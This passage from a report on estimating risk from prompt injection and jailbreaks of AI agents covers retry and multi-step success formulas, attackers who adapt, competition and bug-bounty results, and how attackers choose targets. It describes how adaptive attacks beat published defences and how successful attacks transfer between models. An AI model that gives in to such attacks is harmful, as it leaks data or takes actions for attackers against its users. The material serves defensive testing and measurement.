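For example, if 100 attempts break 60% of requests and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

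Feng and colleagues tested all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, then used random samples of 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for their baseline, which applied the cumulative formula to each request's observed success rate. The baseline's forecasts are too low because it predicts no success for any request that had none in the first 100 attempts sampled.

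These forecasts were fairly easy because they extrapolated to only ten times as many attempts as the data covered, and the true attack success rate at 1,000 attempts was at least 72% in all 12 cases. When an agent rarely fails, the analyst has far fewer successful attacks from which to estimate α. Nine of the 12 forecasts were also too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The largest error was 6 points, for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. The beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 cases and was borderline in the case with the largest error.

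Feng and colleagues stress that α and β describe the tested requests under one attack, model and judge, so a different set of requests may change the whole forecast. Testing more requests helps. In their calculations for one typical pair of values, 10,000 attempts gave the most precise estimate of α when spread over 1,000 requests, with ten attempts at each. When successes are as rare as in the Opus 5 coding test, ten attempts per target would probably be too few to show how much success rates vary between targets.

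*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar beta-binomial fit. The researchers give each new attempt to the target with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest targets determine the results when there are many attempts. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts, which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. But with 10,000 attempts per target to check against, they could not measure rates below about 1 in 10,000, and a large company may need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond that. The method also assumes that each target's rate stays fixed, which excludes attackers who learn from their failures.

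The power law may be only an approximation. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested five open models and found that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows. The rates looked closer to log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer targets with rates extremely close to zero than a beta distribution does, so the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any fixed power law. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to small budgets will understate success at very large ones. SABER's forecasts mostly missed in that direction.

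Some targets may be unbreakable, for instance because a filter always blocks the attack. Feng and colleagues extend the model to let a share π of targets have a breach rate of zero, so success levels off at 1 − π. Estimating π from a short test is risky because a target with a breach rate of 0.1% per attempt has an 82% chance of withstanding 200 attempts, and it then looks the same as an unbreakable one.

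### Attackers who get caught

Attackers cannot always keep trying. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Fair ASR* that people who attack commercial models also face rate limits and account suspensions.

Let d be the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker stopped for good. An attempt succeeds with probability p, fails and ends the campaign with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance that the campaign eventually succeeds is therefore

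p / (p + d − pd)

Without detection, an attacker who never gives up is certain to succeed as long as p is above zero. The table shows how quickly detection lowers the chance of success at a breach rate of 0.3%.

| Chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker stopped | Chance of eventual success | Average attempts before the campaign ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 75% | 250 |
| 1% | 23% | 77 |
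| 5% | 5.7% | 19 |
| 20% | 1.5% | 5 |

If the email company has a 5% chance of stopping an attacker after each failed attempt, its ceiling on successful campaigns falls from about 23 to about 10 a year, assuming 200 campaigns of up to 40 emails each. Detection helps a weak target much less. In the computer-use scenario, where the breach rate is 7.5%, 62% of attackers would still get through with the same 5% chance of detection.

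The company has to measure d, for which the cautious figure is the lower bound. If its staff stop the attacker after 3 of 60 failed attempts in an unannounced exercise, the estimate of d is 5% and the 95% lower bound is about 1.4%. The attacker's chance of eventual success is about 18% at the lower bound, compared with 5.7% at the estimate.

The formula also assumes that a stopped attacker does not try again. An attacker who can open new accounts, or send from new addresses, can start over each time. At p = 0.3% and d = 5%, an attacker with 12 accounts has an even chance of success, and the average attacker needs about 18. The total number of attempts still averages 333, as it would without detection, so detection only makes the attacker pay for more accounts. If each address costs $2, the attacker pays about $35 per breach. Detection does more if the company can recognise the same attacker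 behind different addresses, or block a suspicious message for all its customers at once.

Attacking many targets in parallel has a similar effect. Someone who sends one email to each of 1,000 inboxes never fails twice at the same inbox, so a rule that counts failures per inbox will not trigger. At a breach rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one breach is again 95%. Speed also helps the attacker. If all 1,000 emails arrive within an hour and staff don't review alerts until the next day, d is effectively zero.

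Prompt injection is particularly hard to control by suspending accounts, because someone who plants an injection in an email or on a web page doesn't need an account with the agent's provider. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually one of its users.

### What a test report should state

A single success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues compared best-of-N jailbreaking with TAP, a method in which another language model writes and refines the attacks. Within five attempts, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and best-of-N on 43.5%, but within 100 attempts best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. A report should therefore give success rates for several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, or show the whole curve.

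Testers should also report what counts as one attempt. He et al. count every response that the target model generates, even when several come from one request. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun et al. (2026) test whether agents will carry out harmful tasks over a conversation. They let the attacker try up to ten strategies, each with up to ten turns. "Success within ten attempts" could therefore mean success within up to ten messages or up to a hundred.

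Talokar and colleagues analyze how long an attacker takes to first succeed, much as medical researchers analyze how long patients survive after treatment. Their discovery curve shows the cumulative share of cases in which the attacker has succeeded after each new strategy. They also estimate the hazard, which is the chance that a strategy succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. A falling hazard would be consistent with targets that differ in difficulty, while a rising one may mean that the attacker is learning.

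The curve of success rate against the number of strategies allowed can be summarised in one number by adding up its values over all the budgets. Suppose an attacker breaks each of two agents in half of the cases within ten strategies. If every success against the first agent comes with the first strategy, the success rate is 0.5 at all ten budgets and the total is 5. The total for the second agent is only 0.5 if every success comes with the tenth strategy, although both agents have the same final success rate.

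Finally, the report needs to state the stopping rule, because many testers stop at the first success. This saves money, but hard targets then receive more attempts, so dividing successes by attempts gives them too much weight. Suppose one target has a breach rate of 50%, another is immune, and the testers allow up to 100 attempts at each. On average, they will make two attempts at the first target and 100 at the second, and record one success in about 102 attempts, or 1%, although the average breach rate of the two targets is 25%. Anthropic's coding and computer-use figures avoid this problem because the attacker made 200 attempts at every scenario, including those it had already breached.

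## Bound attacks that need several steps

The retry formula covers attacks that succeed or fail in a single step, but some of the most harmful attacks take several. To steal money through the email agent, an attacker might have to get it to find an unpaid invoice, change the account number and forward the invoice to the finance department. An agent that occasionally does each of these things will very rarely do all three in a row, so a test of the whole task will usually record no successful attacks.

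Testers therefore often divide a harmful task into steps and run the agent several times on each step from a prepared starting state. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this method in 2024, in "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities". *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* gives the example of a two-step task in which each step succeeds one time in 20, so the whole task succeeds one time in 400. In 100 runs of the whole task, about 95 fail at the first step and give almost no information about the second, and there is a 78% chance that none succeeds. With about the same amount of computation, testers can run each step 100 times and expect five successes at each. This cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 9.5. Dividing the task further helps less and less, and eight steps are nearly as good as sixteen.

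Step tests also show where an agent fails. In one task in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents that do security work, Gemini 2.5 Flash never got far enough in most of its failed runs to find anything it could reuse. This made it seem bad at reusing earlier findings.

### What a failed attempt erases

Multiplying the bounds for the steps gives an upper bound on the chance that one run completes every step without a failure. The risk of a long campaign also depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model a task as k steps in a fixed order and give a campaign a budget of B attempts, where each attempt is one try at a single step, not the whole task.

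Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the start, so it needs k successes in a row. Such a run can end at attempt k, at attempt k + 1, and so on up to attempt B, which makes B − k + 1 possible positions. If every step succeeds with probability p, the run at each position has probability p^k. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

(B − k + 1) × p^k, or about B × p^k

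If the agent keeps its progress, as a burglar keeps a stolen key, a failure costs only the attempt. The agent then needs k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts those are, so the chance is about

(Bp)^k / k!

The first approximation needs B × p^k to be well below 1, and the second needs B × p to be well below 1.

Suppose each of the three steps in the invoice attack succeeds 0.3% of the time and the attacker makes 40 attempts. Under full reset, the chance of success is about 40 × 0.003³, or one in a million. If the attacker keeps the progress, the chance is about (40 × 0.003)³/6, or 0.029% (the exact figure is 0.025%). The gap widens quickly as the number of attempts grows.

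| Attempts | One-step attack | Three steps, full reset | Three steps, progress kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 11% | 0.0001% | 0.025% |
| 400 | 70% | 0.001% | 12% |
| 4,000 | over 99.9% | 0.01% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who keeps their progress after a failed step needs 1,000 attempts on average, three times as many as for a one-step attack, but one who has to start again after each failure needs about 37 million.

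Some agent systems normally keep progress between attempts. The system in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) saves the agent's workspace and notes whenever an attempt passes a step, and later attempts continue from there. Its developers use this to collect training examples of long tasks, but an attacker could save progress on a harmful task in the same way.

Many tasks fall between the two extremes because they save progress only at some points. For example, a task might have four steps that each succeed 1% of the time, with progress saved only after the first. The first step takes about 100 attempts, while completing the other three in an unbroken run takes about a million. A campaign of 10,000 attempts will almost certainly pass the first step and has about a 1% chance of completing the rest, so the first step adds almost no protection. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that for rare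 risks and long campaigns, the most efficient test uses nearly all its runs on the stretches that remain hard, divided equally among their steps.

### What forty clean runs cover

Phuong and colleagues tested whether models could carry out tasks relevant to self-proliferation, such as setting up their own infrastructure. They divided one task, "Implement paper", into four steps. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every step. From those 40 runs per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated a Bayesian upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a single complete run succeeds, but they made no claim about campaigns.

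Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out how many attempts the same record would cover if the chance of completing the task must stay at or below 1% with 97.5% confidence.

1. Find the highest success rates compatible with the record. If every step succeeds with probability p, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − p)^40, which falls to 2.5% when p is 8.81%. Unequal rates that fit the record just as well have a smaller product, so equal rates are the worst case for a single run.
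2. Multiply the four rates. 0.0881^4 is about one in 16,600. Multiplying four separate 97.5% bounds, each 31% after ten clean runs, would give only one in 110, because it assumes the worst at every step at once.
3. Apply the rule for failures. Under full reset, (B − 3) × 0.0881^4 stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance of at least four successes is 0.82% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the record covers only 10.

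The limit of 169 attempts is slightly lower than necessary, because the formula allows a run of four successes to begin at any attempt, although a run can begin only when the agent is at the start of the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raised the limit to 185 with a computer-assisted proof that checked every combination of rates compatible with the record. At 186 attempts, equal rates of 8.81% put the risk just over 1%.

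The choice between 169 and 185 matters far less than the choice of rule. If an analyst assumed full reset and approved 169 attempts, but the agent kept its progress, the upper bound on the risk would be over 99.9% instead of 1%.

More testing helps much more under full reset. The table uses the same targets and the analytic bound for full reset.

| Clean runs at each of four steps | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, progress kept |
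| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of clean test runs halves the bound on each of the four rates, so the budget under full reset grows by a factor of about 2^4, or 16. If progress is kept, the budget only about doubles. To cover a million attempts at a risk of one in 10,000, testers would need about 1,200 clean runs in total under full reset and about 16 million if progress is kept.

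### When the step bounds fail

These budgets hold only if the agent must pass every step in sequence, with no other route to the goal, and if no history of earlier attempts raises the chance of success at a step above the rate that the test bounds. A clean step test cannot confirm either condition. The attempts don't need to be independent.

Agents often succeed by routes other than the planned one. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared step estimates with whole-task results on ten tasks. They ran every step and every whole task 100 times, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The true success rate fell outside the step method's 97.5% interval for one task when a run counted as a success only if the agent passed each step in the planned order. It fell outside for seven tasks when any run with the right final answer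 counted, and the step method consistently underestimated the rate.

The tasks were chosen to be strongly sequential, so the error would probably be larger for most real tasks. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a fuller account of the same experiments, describes how agents departed from the planned steps. One agent solved a speed problem in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour. Another task had a step with only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed every earlier step could still guess the right answer one time in 12.

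Prepared states can distort the estimate in either direction. In the one task that fell outside the interval under strict counting, the true success rate was 1%. The agent began the second step from its own poor solutions to the first, and the estimate was too low. When the researchers replaced those solutions with one written by a person, the estimate rose to 4.3%. A state that testers have tidied up may therefore be easier than the one an agent reaches by itself, and a badly built one may be harder.

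A hidden common cause breaks the second condition. Suppose that in 1% of sessions the agent has lost its safety instructions and does whatever an attacker asks, and in all others it refuses everything. Testers who start each run in a new session will measure a success rate of 1% at every step. For a two-step attack with one attempt at each step, multiplying these rates gives one in 10,000. The true chance is 1%, because an agent that complies at the first step will also comply at the second. With four steps, the product falls to one in 100 million, but the true chance is still 1%.

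This is Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' counterexample, with an invented cause added. It shows why a limit on the average success rate isn't enough. The rate has to stay under the limit after every possible history, including one in which the agent has just complied. Here, the 40 clean runs show only that at most 8.8% of sessions are bad, so the ceiling on completing the task is also 8.8%, nearly 1,500 times the ceiling of one in 16,600 for a single run. If the testers did all 40 runs in one session, they would count as one run.

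Benchmarks of ordinary office work often make the same independence assumption. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) explains agents' low completion rates by raising the pass rate at one checkpoint to the power of the number of checkpoints. By that calculation, an agent with an 80% pass rate would finish 1.2% of tasks with 20 checkpoints. But if it passed every checkpoint in four runs out of five and none in the fifth, it would have the same pass rate and finish 80% of tasks. If the task were harmful, wrongly assuming independence would make the agent look much safer than it is.

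### Bounds that do not assume independence

Engineers who test safety software have a method that allows for common causes. In nuclear power stations, they sometimes cannot run all the parts of a protection system together before installation, so they test the parts separately. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive an upper bound for the whole system from those tests when no part has failed:

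ln(1/α) / N_min

Here α is the permitted chance of error. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3, which is the 3 in the rule of three. To find N_min, the analyst lists every set of parts whose joint failure would make the system fail, adds up the tests for each set, and takes the smallest total.

Suppose the email agent and its mail filter each have 1,000 clean trials, and private data leaks only when both fail. The two then form the only set of parts whose joint failure causes a leak, so N_min is 2,000 and the bound is 0.15%. Multiplying their separate bounds would give 0.0009%, but the higher bound allows for the worst case, in which the emails that fool the agent are exactly the ones that get past the filter. Running 2,000 clean trials of the agent and filter together would give the same 0.15% bound, so testing them separately doesn't tighten it. If either failure alone caused a leak, N_min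 would be 1,000 and the bound 0.3%.

An attack that needs several steps works like the first case, with the agent's success at a step replacing a part's failure, because the harm occurs only if the agent succeeds at every step. For one pass through Phuong and colleagues' task, the formula gives ln(40)/40, or 9.2%, a slightly high approximation of the 8.8% for the hidden common cause. The one-in-16,600 bound is stronger only because it assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely than the test allows. A company that cannot defend that assumption should use the weaker bound.

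The formula also helps testers divide a fixed number of tests among a system's parts. Bishop and Povyakalo consider a system that fails if one critical part fails or if two other parts fail together. Splitting 3,000 tests equally among the three parts gives a bound of 0.3%. Giving 1,500 to the critical part and 750 to each of the others lowers the bound to 0.2%. For more complicated systems, *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) uses linear programming to find the best split, in which some parts may need no tests.

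### Choosing between step tests and whole-task tests

Step tests save the most effort when the agent almost never completes the whole task, the steps can happen in only one order, and the testers can reproduce the state at the start of each step. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* gives the example of setting up a Bitcoin wallet. It is hard to imagine a way to do this other than downloading the software, creating the wallet and then generating an address.

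Whole-task tests are necessary when the agent can choose its own route. For example, an agent can fix the bugs in a program in any order or build a website in many ways. Whole-task tests are also necessary when the hard part is deciding what to do, such as choosing the right experiment for a new weapon, because starting the agent from a prepared state would reveal that decision. They are needed too when earlier success may make later success more likely, either through a common cause or because the agent learns during the task.

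Even a fairly small number of whole-task runs can show that a prediction based on step tests is wrong. If the step tests predict one success in 400 runs and three of 100 whole-task runs succeed, the prediction is almost certainly too low, because three or more successes would occur only 0.2% of the time if it were right. Testers should record which steps the agent completed in each run to see whether it skipped any.

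The strongest models now complete long attacks often enough that testers can measure success on the whole attack instead of dividing it up. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Those ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for its success rate on the whole attack, with no assumption about how the steps relate.

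The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Its results therefore can't show how much progress an intruder would lose after a mistake in a defended network, where staff might close the stolen account or disconnect the machine. A company can measure this in an exercise with its own security staff. Until then, it should calculate the risk as if the attacker loses no progress after a mistake.

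## Allow for attackers who adapt

The formulas for retries and multi-step attacks assume that failed attempts never raise an attacker's later chance of success above the tested rate. Attackers who learn from their failures break that assumption. For example, a lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tries 40 of them has a 0.4% chance of opening it. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 40 tries.

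An agent's replies can give an attacker the same kind of help. Suppose the email agent has a breach rate of 0.3% for the first email in a campaign, and each failure teaches the attacker enough to raise the rate by a tenth. By the fortieth email the rate is 12%. The chance of at least one breach in k attempts is now

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

For the 40 emails, this comes to 75%, compared with 11% at a fixed rate. A test of first attempts measures only p₁.

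Adaptive attackers also reuse whatever works. Suppose one wording in 50,000 reliably makes the agent leak data. A test of 1,000 random wordings will miss it 98% of the time and give the usual bound of 0.3%. An attacker who finds that wording will use it in every email, and nearly all of them will succeed. As Kaur points out, the bound from a clean test does not apply to inputs chosen in another way unless some assumption links them to the tested inputs.

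The number of attacks isn't fixed either, because attackers choose their targets and prefer weak ones.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, in tests that used lists of known attacks or automated methods that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method for each defence and revised the attacks based on the results. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

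Two of the defences only change the prompt. They let through as few as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For a model trained to ignore injections, the rates were 2% and 96%. The most resistant of four separate detectors still failed 71% of the time.

The adaptive attackers also had far more computing power, by design, and those facing detectors saw the detector's confidence score after each try. So the gap between 1% and 95% reflects extra computing power and information as well as adaptation. But real attackers may have these advantages too, and the low success rates of fixed attacks did not indicate how high the rates would be for adaptive ones.

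OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 shows how much the choice of attacks matters for a single model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack other models, and OpenAI used that model's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The second row of the table comes from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition, replayed | 0% |
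| GPT-Red's injections typed directly into the chat | 0.05% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks and unfamiliar types of task, both kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

A company that had only the first row would report a clean test. The low figures against GPT-Red also need careful interpretation, because GPT-5.6 had trained against that attacker. They resemble the results of an agent retested after its developers fixed the failures found the first time, and an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often.

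### What two public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition, run by Gray Swan, in which anyone could attack AI agents for prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition, in which an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user.

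| | First competition | Second competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the first competition, participants broke every model in every scenario. In the second, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini in all 37.

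These averages hide large differences between attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The average participant made about 585 attempts, or little more than one for each combination of model and scenario.

Attackers can also reuse each other's work. The organisers of the first competition collected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them on a set of models that included two from outside the competition. A single attack per scenario was enough to break models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten were enough to break most models in nearly all of them. An attacker who inherits a good collection therefore starts with a success rate far above the 3.4% average.

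How well an attack transfers to other models depends on which model it first broke. In Dziemian and colleagues' replays, attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) gives transfer rates of 15% to 50% for the first competition. An attacker can therefore practise on one company's model before attacking another's, but practising on a weak model helps little against a strong one.

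Collections of old attacks become less useful as developers train models against them. By June 2026 Anthropic had stopped using the first competition's collection as its main benchmark for comparing models, because recent Claude models resisted almost all of the attacks in it.

### How success grows with effort

The retry formula treats 100 attempts as independent. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that saw the result of each attempt before making the next. Both used the same language model, with no special training as an attacker. For the same number of attempts, the one that saw the results succeeded more often, and the gap widened as attempts increased. Extrapolating from independent retries will therefore understate what a persistent attacker can do, and the error grows with the number of attempts.

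An attacker's success curve can flatten out even when the remaining targets are still vulnerable. Wallace and colleagues set GPT-Red and an ordinary model, GPT-5.5, to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. The two did about equally well in the easy scenarios, but in the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked. A tester who had used only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that the hard scenarios were unbreakable.

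The second competition leaves it unclear whether attackers improved with practice. Successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, as they would at a fixed breach rate. But the totals pool hundreds of people who moved freely between scenarios, so newcomers' failures may have offset the progress of those who were learning. Successes against several models also rose faster for a time, which Dziemian and colleagues think may mark the discovery of an effective method that people then reused.

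### Make the campaign the trial

The main fix is to change what counts as one trial. Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as a single trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the answers to earlier ones. For a second trial, someone else has to start from the beginning, without the first person's notes.

If 30 independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is

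1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

The bound holds whether each campaign made 40 attempts or 4,000, and regardless of how the breach rate changed during the campaign. If the email company faces 200 such campaigns a year, the bound works out to 19 successful ones. If one of the 30 campaigns had succeeded, the bound would rise to 14.9%.

The company loses no precision by doing this. Suppose each of the 30 campaigns made 40 attempts. An analyst who treated all 1,200 attempts as i.i.d. would get a bound of 0.25% per attempt, and the retry formula would turn that into 9.5% per campaign, exactly the same figure. The analyst could also calculate a bound for campaigns of 400 attempts, which is 63%. That step isn't valid when attackers adapt, so the company can learn about longer campaigns only by running them.

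The main obstacle is labour, since a bound of 1% takes 299 clean campaigns, or almost 600 days of work if each takes an expert two days. Automated attackers need less labour, but 30 runs of one program may all miss the same attacks, as may people who work together. If five teams run six campaigns each and the correlation within teams is 0.5, the formula for clustered trials treats the 30 campaigns as about nine independent ones, which gives a bound of roughly 30%.

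The bound also applies only to attackers with the skill, time and knowledge of those in the test. If novices run 20 of the 30 campaigns and experts run ten, the 9.5% bound applies to that mixture, and the bound for experts alone is 26%.

### Choose attackers who can find a weakness

A test should include both people and automated attackers, since it is hard to predict which will do better. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues found that an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human competition together succeeded every time. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had broken GPT-5.1 in 84% of a competition's scenarios, while people had done so in 13%. We can't tell from these results which is stronger, because the two comparisons used different targets and the first compared one program with the combined results of over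 500 people.

Attackers in a safety test should also know how the defences work. One of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested relies on a hidden check. Their search beat it 76% of the time without being designed for it, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how the check worked. They recommend giving human testers the details of every defence.

How much a company learns from a failed campaign depends on how well the attackers can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. Let q₁ be the chance that a team breaks an unsafe agent and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. Kaur's likelihood ratio for a clean test applies here too, so n failed campaigns multiply the odds that the agent is unsafe by

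[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

The first three rows below use Kaur's illustrative values, and the last is an invented weak team.

| Chance of breaking an unsafe agent | Chance of breaking a safe agent | Failed campaigns | Fall in the odds that the agent is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9-fold |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6-fold |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | None |
| 5% | 1% | 30 | 3.4-fold |

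One failed campaign by the first team gives more evidence than 30 failed campaigns by the weak team, and about as much as 4,400 clean prompts in a fixed test that compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But a team that breaks safe and unsafe agents equally often gives the company no way to tell them apart, however high its success rate, so Kaur considers the attack success rate the wrong measure of a testing method.

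To estimate q₁, the company needs a positive control, an agent it already knows is unsafe. Suppose a team breaks such an agent in 18 of 20 campaigns. The estimate of q₁ is 90%, but its 95% lower bound is 72%. At that lower bound, with q₀ at 10%, a failed campaign cuts the odds that an agent is unsafe only about threefold. Kaur says that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never publish how often their testers break them. q₀ is harder to estimate because it requires an agent that everyone agrees is safe enough, so a cautious analyst uses an upper bound for it.

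### What a bug bounty adds

A bug bounty pays outsiders for attacks that work, so it brings in people and ideas the company would not have chosen. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran one for a week, with 11 new scenarios and the models' names hidden. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.19%, for both Sonnet 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8, to 14.29% for the most vulnerable model.

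The same system card reports very different results for other attackers. The table shows success rates when the models reason before acting and Anthropic's extra safeguards are not in place.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty, all scenarios | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| Bounty, computer use only | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Automated attacker, computer use | 2.25% | 7.14% |
| Professional attackers, browser use | 0.93% | 31.5% |

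A company that relied on the bounty would consider the two models equally safe, although Opus 4.8 failed 34 times as often as the other model in the browser test. In computer use, the automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 100 times as often as the bounty hunters did. Both the attackers and the scenarios differed, so the figures do not show which mattered more.

The bounty's rules also make its success rate per attempt too low. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, and so had little reason to continue after a success. Tests that stop at the first success have the same bias. A company can avoid it by recording each participant's work on each scenario as one campaign, including the campaigns that fail.

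Pay also affects how hard attackers try. Both public competitions offered about $86 in prizes per participant. A thief who hopes to make $50,000 from one breach has reason to work much harder.

### Attackers who choose their targets

The loss chain has the same form as a formula that analysts have long used to assess terrorism risk: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that such methods can mislead people deciding what to protect, partly because attackers respond to the defences.

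Suppose the email company runs a second agent for customer support, and attackers would gain equally from breaking either. They launch 200 campaigns a year and always attack the weaker agent, which at first is the invoice agent.

| Defence | Success rate, invoice agent | Success rate, support agent | Successes if attackers stay with invoices | Successes if they pick the weaker agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
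| None added | 5% | 3% | 10 | 10 |
| Harden the invoice agent only | 0.5% | 3% | 1 | 6 |
| Improve both | 2% | 2% | 4 | 4 |

Hardening the invoice agent prevents only four breaches a year, because the attackers move to the support agent. The company would estimate nine if it assumed that the number of attacks on each agent stayed the same. Improving both agents a little works better than hardening only the invoice agent.

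Attackers can choose when to attack as well as what to attack. Say the company's mail filter fails one day in 100, and attacks succeed 50% of the time on those days and 0.1% on others. The average success rate is 0.6%, so 200 attacks on random days cause 1.2 breaches. If the attackers can tell when the filter is down and wait for it, the same 200 attacks cause 100. Brown and Cox (2011) similarly argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the chance an attack succeeds depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait for good conditions.

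They also show that a defender can choose the wrong defence by ignoring what attackers may find out. In their example, a terrorist can attempt attack A, with a 30% chance of success, or attack B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or from each of them to 200,000. If the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40% chance of a switch to A. Defending only against B, the obvious choice because B is more likely to succeed, then saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000.

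Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who defend probabilistic risk assessment, the method engineers use to estimate the risk of accidents. Ezell and colleagues argue that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack or a machine failure, and that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of risk. They also object that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work in a full-scale analysis. Brown and Cox reply that a single counterexample disproves a general claim.

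The formula's defenders have a good case for using it to estimate next year's losses with current defences. An analyst who is unsure what attackers know can average over the possibilities. The formula goes wrong when a company uses it to compare defences but assumes the same attack counts for each.

Cox, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, suggests instead predicting the attackers' best response to each possible defence and then choosing the defence with the best result. The last column of the table above uses this method. When the defender cannot tell what attackers know, Brown and Cox suggest listing the plausible attack probabilities and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest.

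### The case that these tests are too harsh

Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each one. Real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know how the target has set up its agent and each retry makes detection more likely.

The conditions of the competitions also favored attackers. Participants in the second one saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Anthropic's bounty also left out the protections that its products add to the model.

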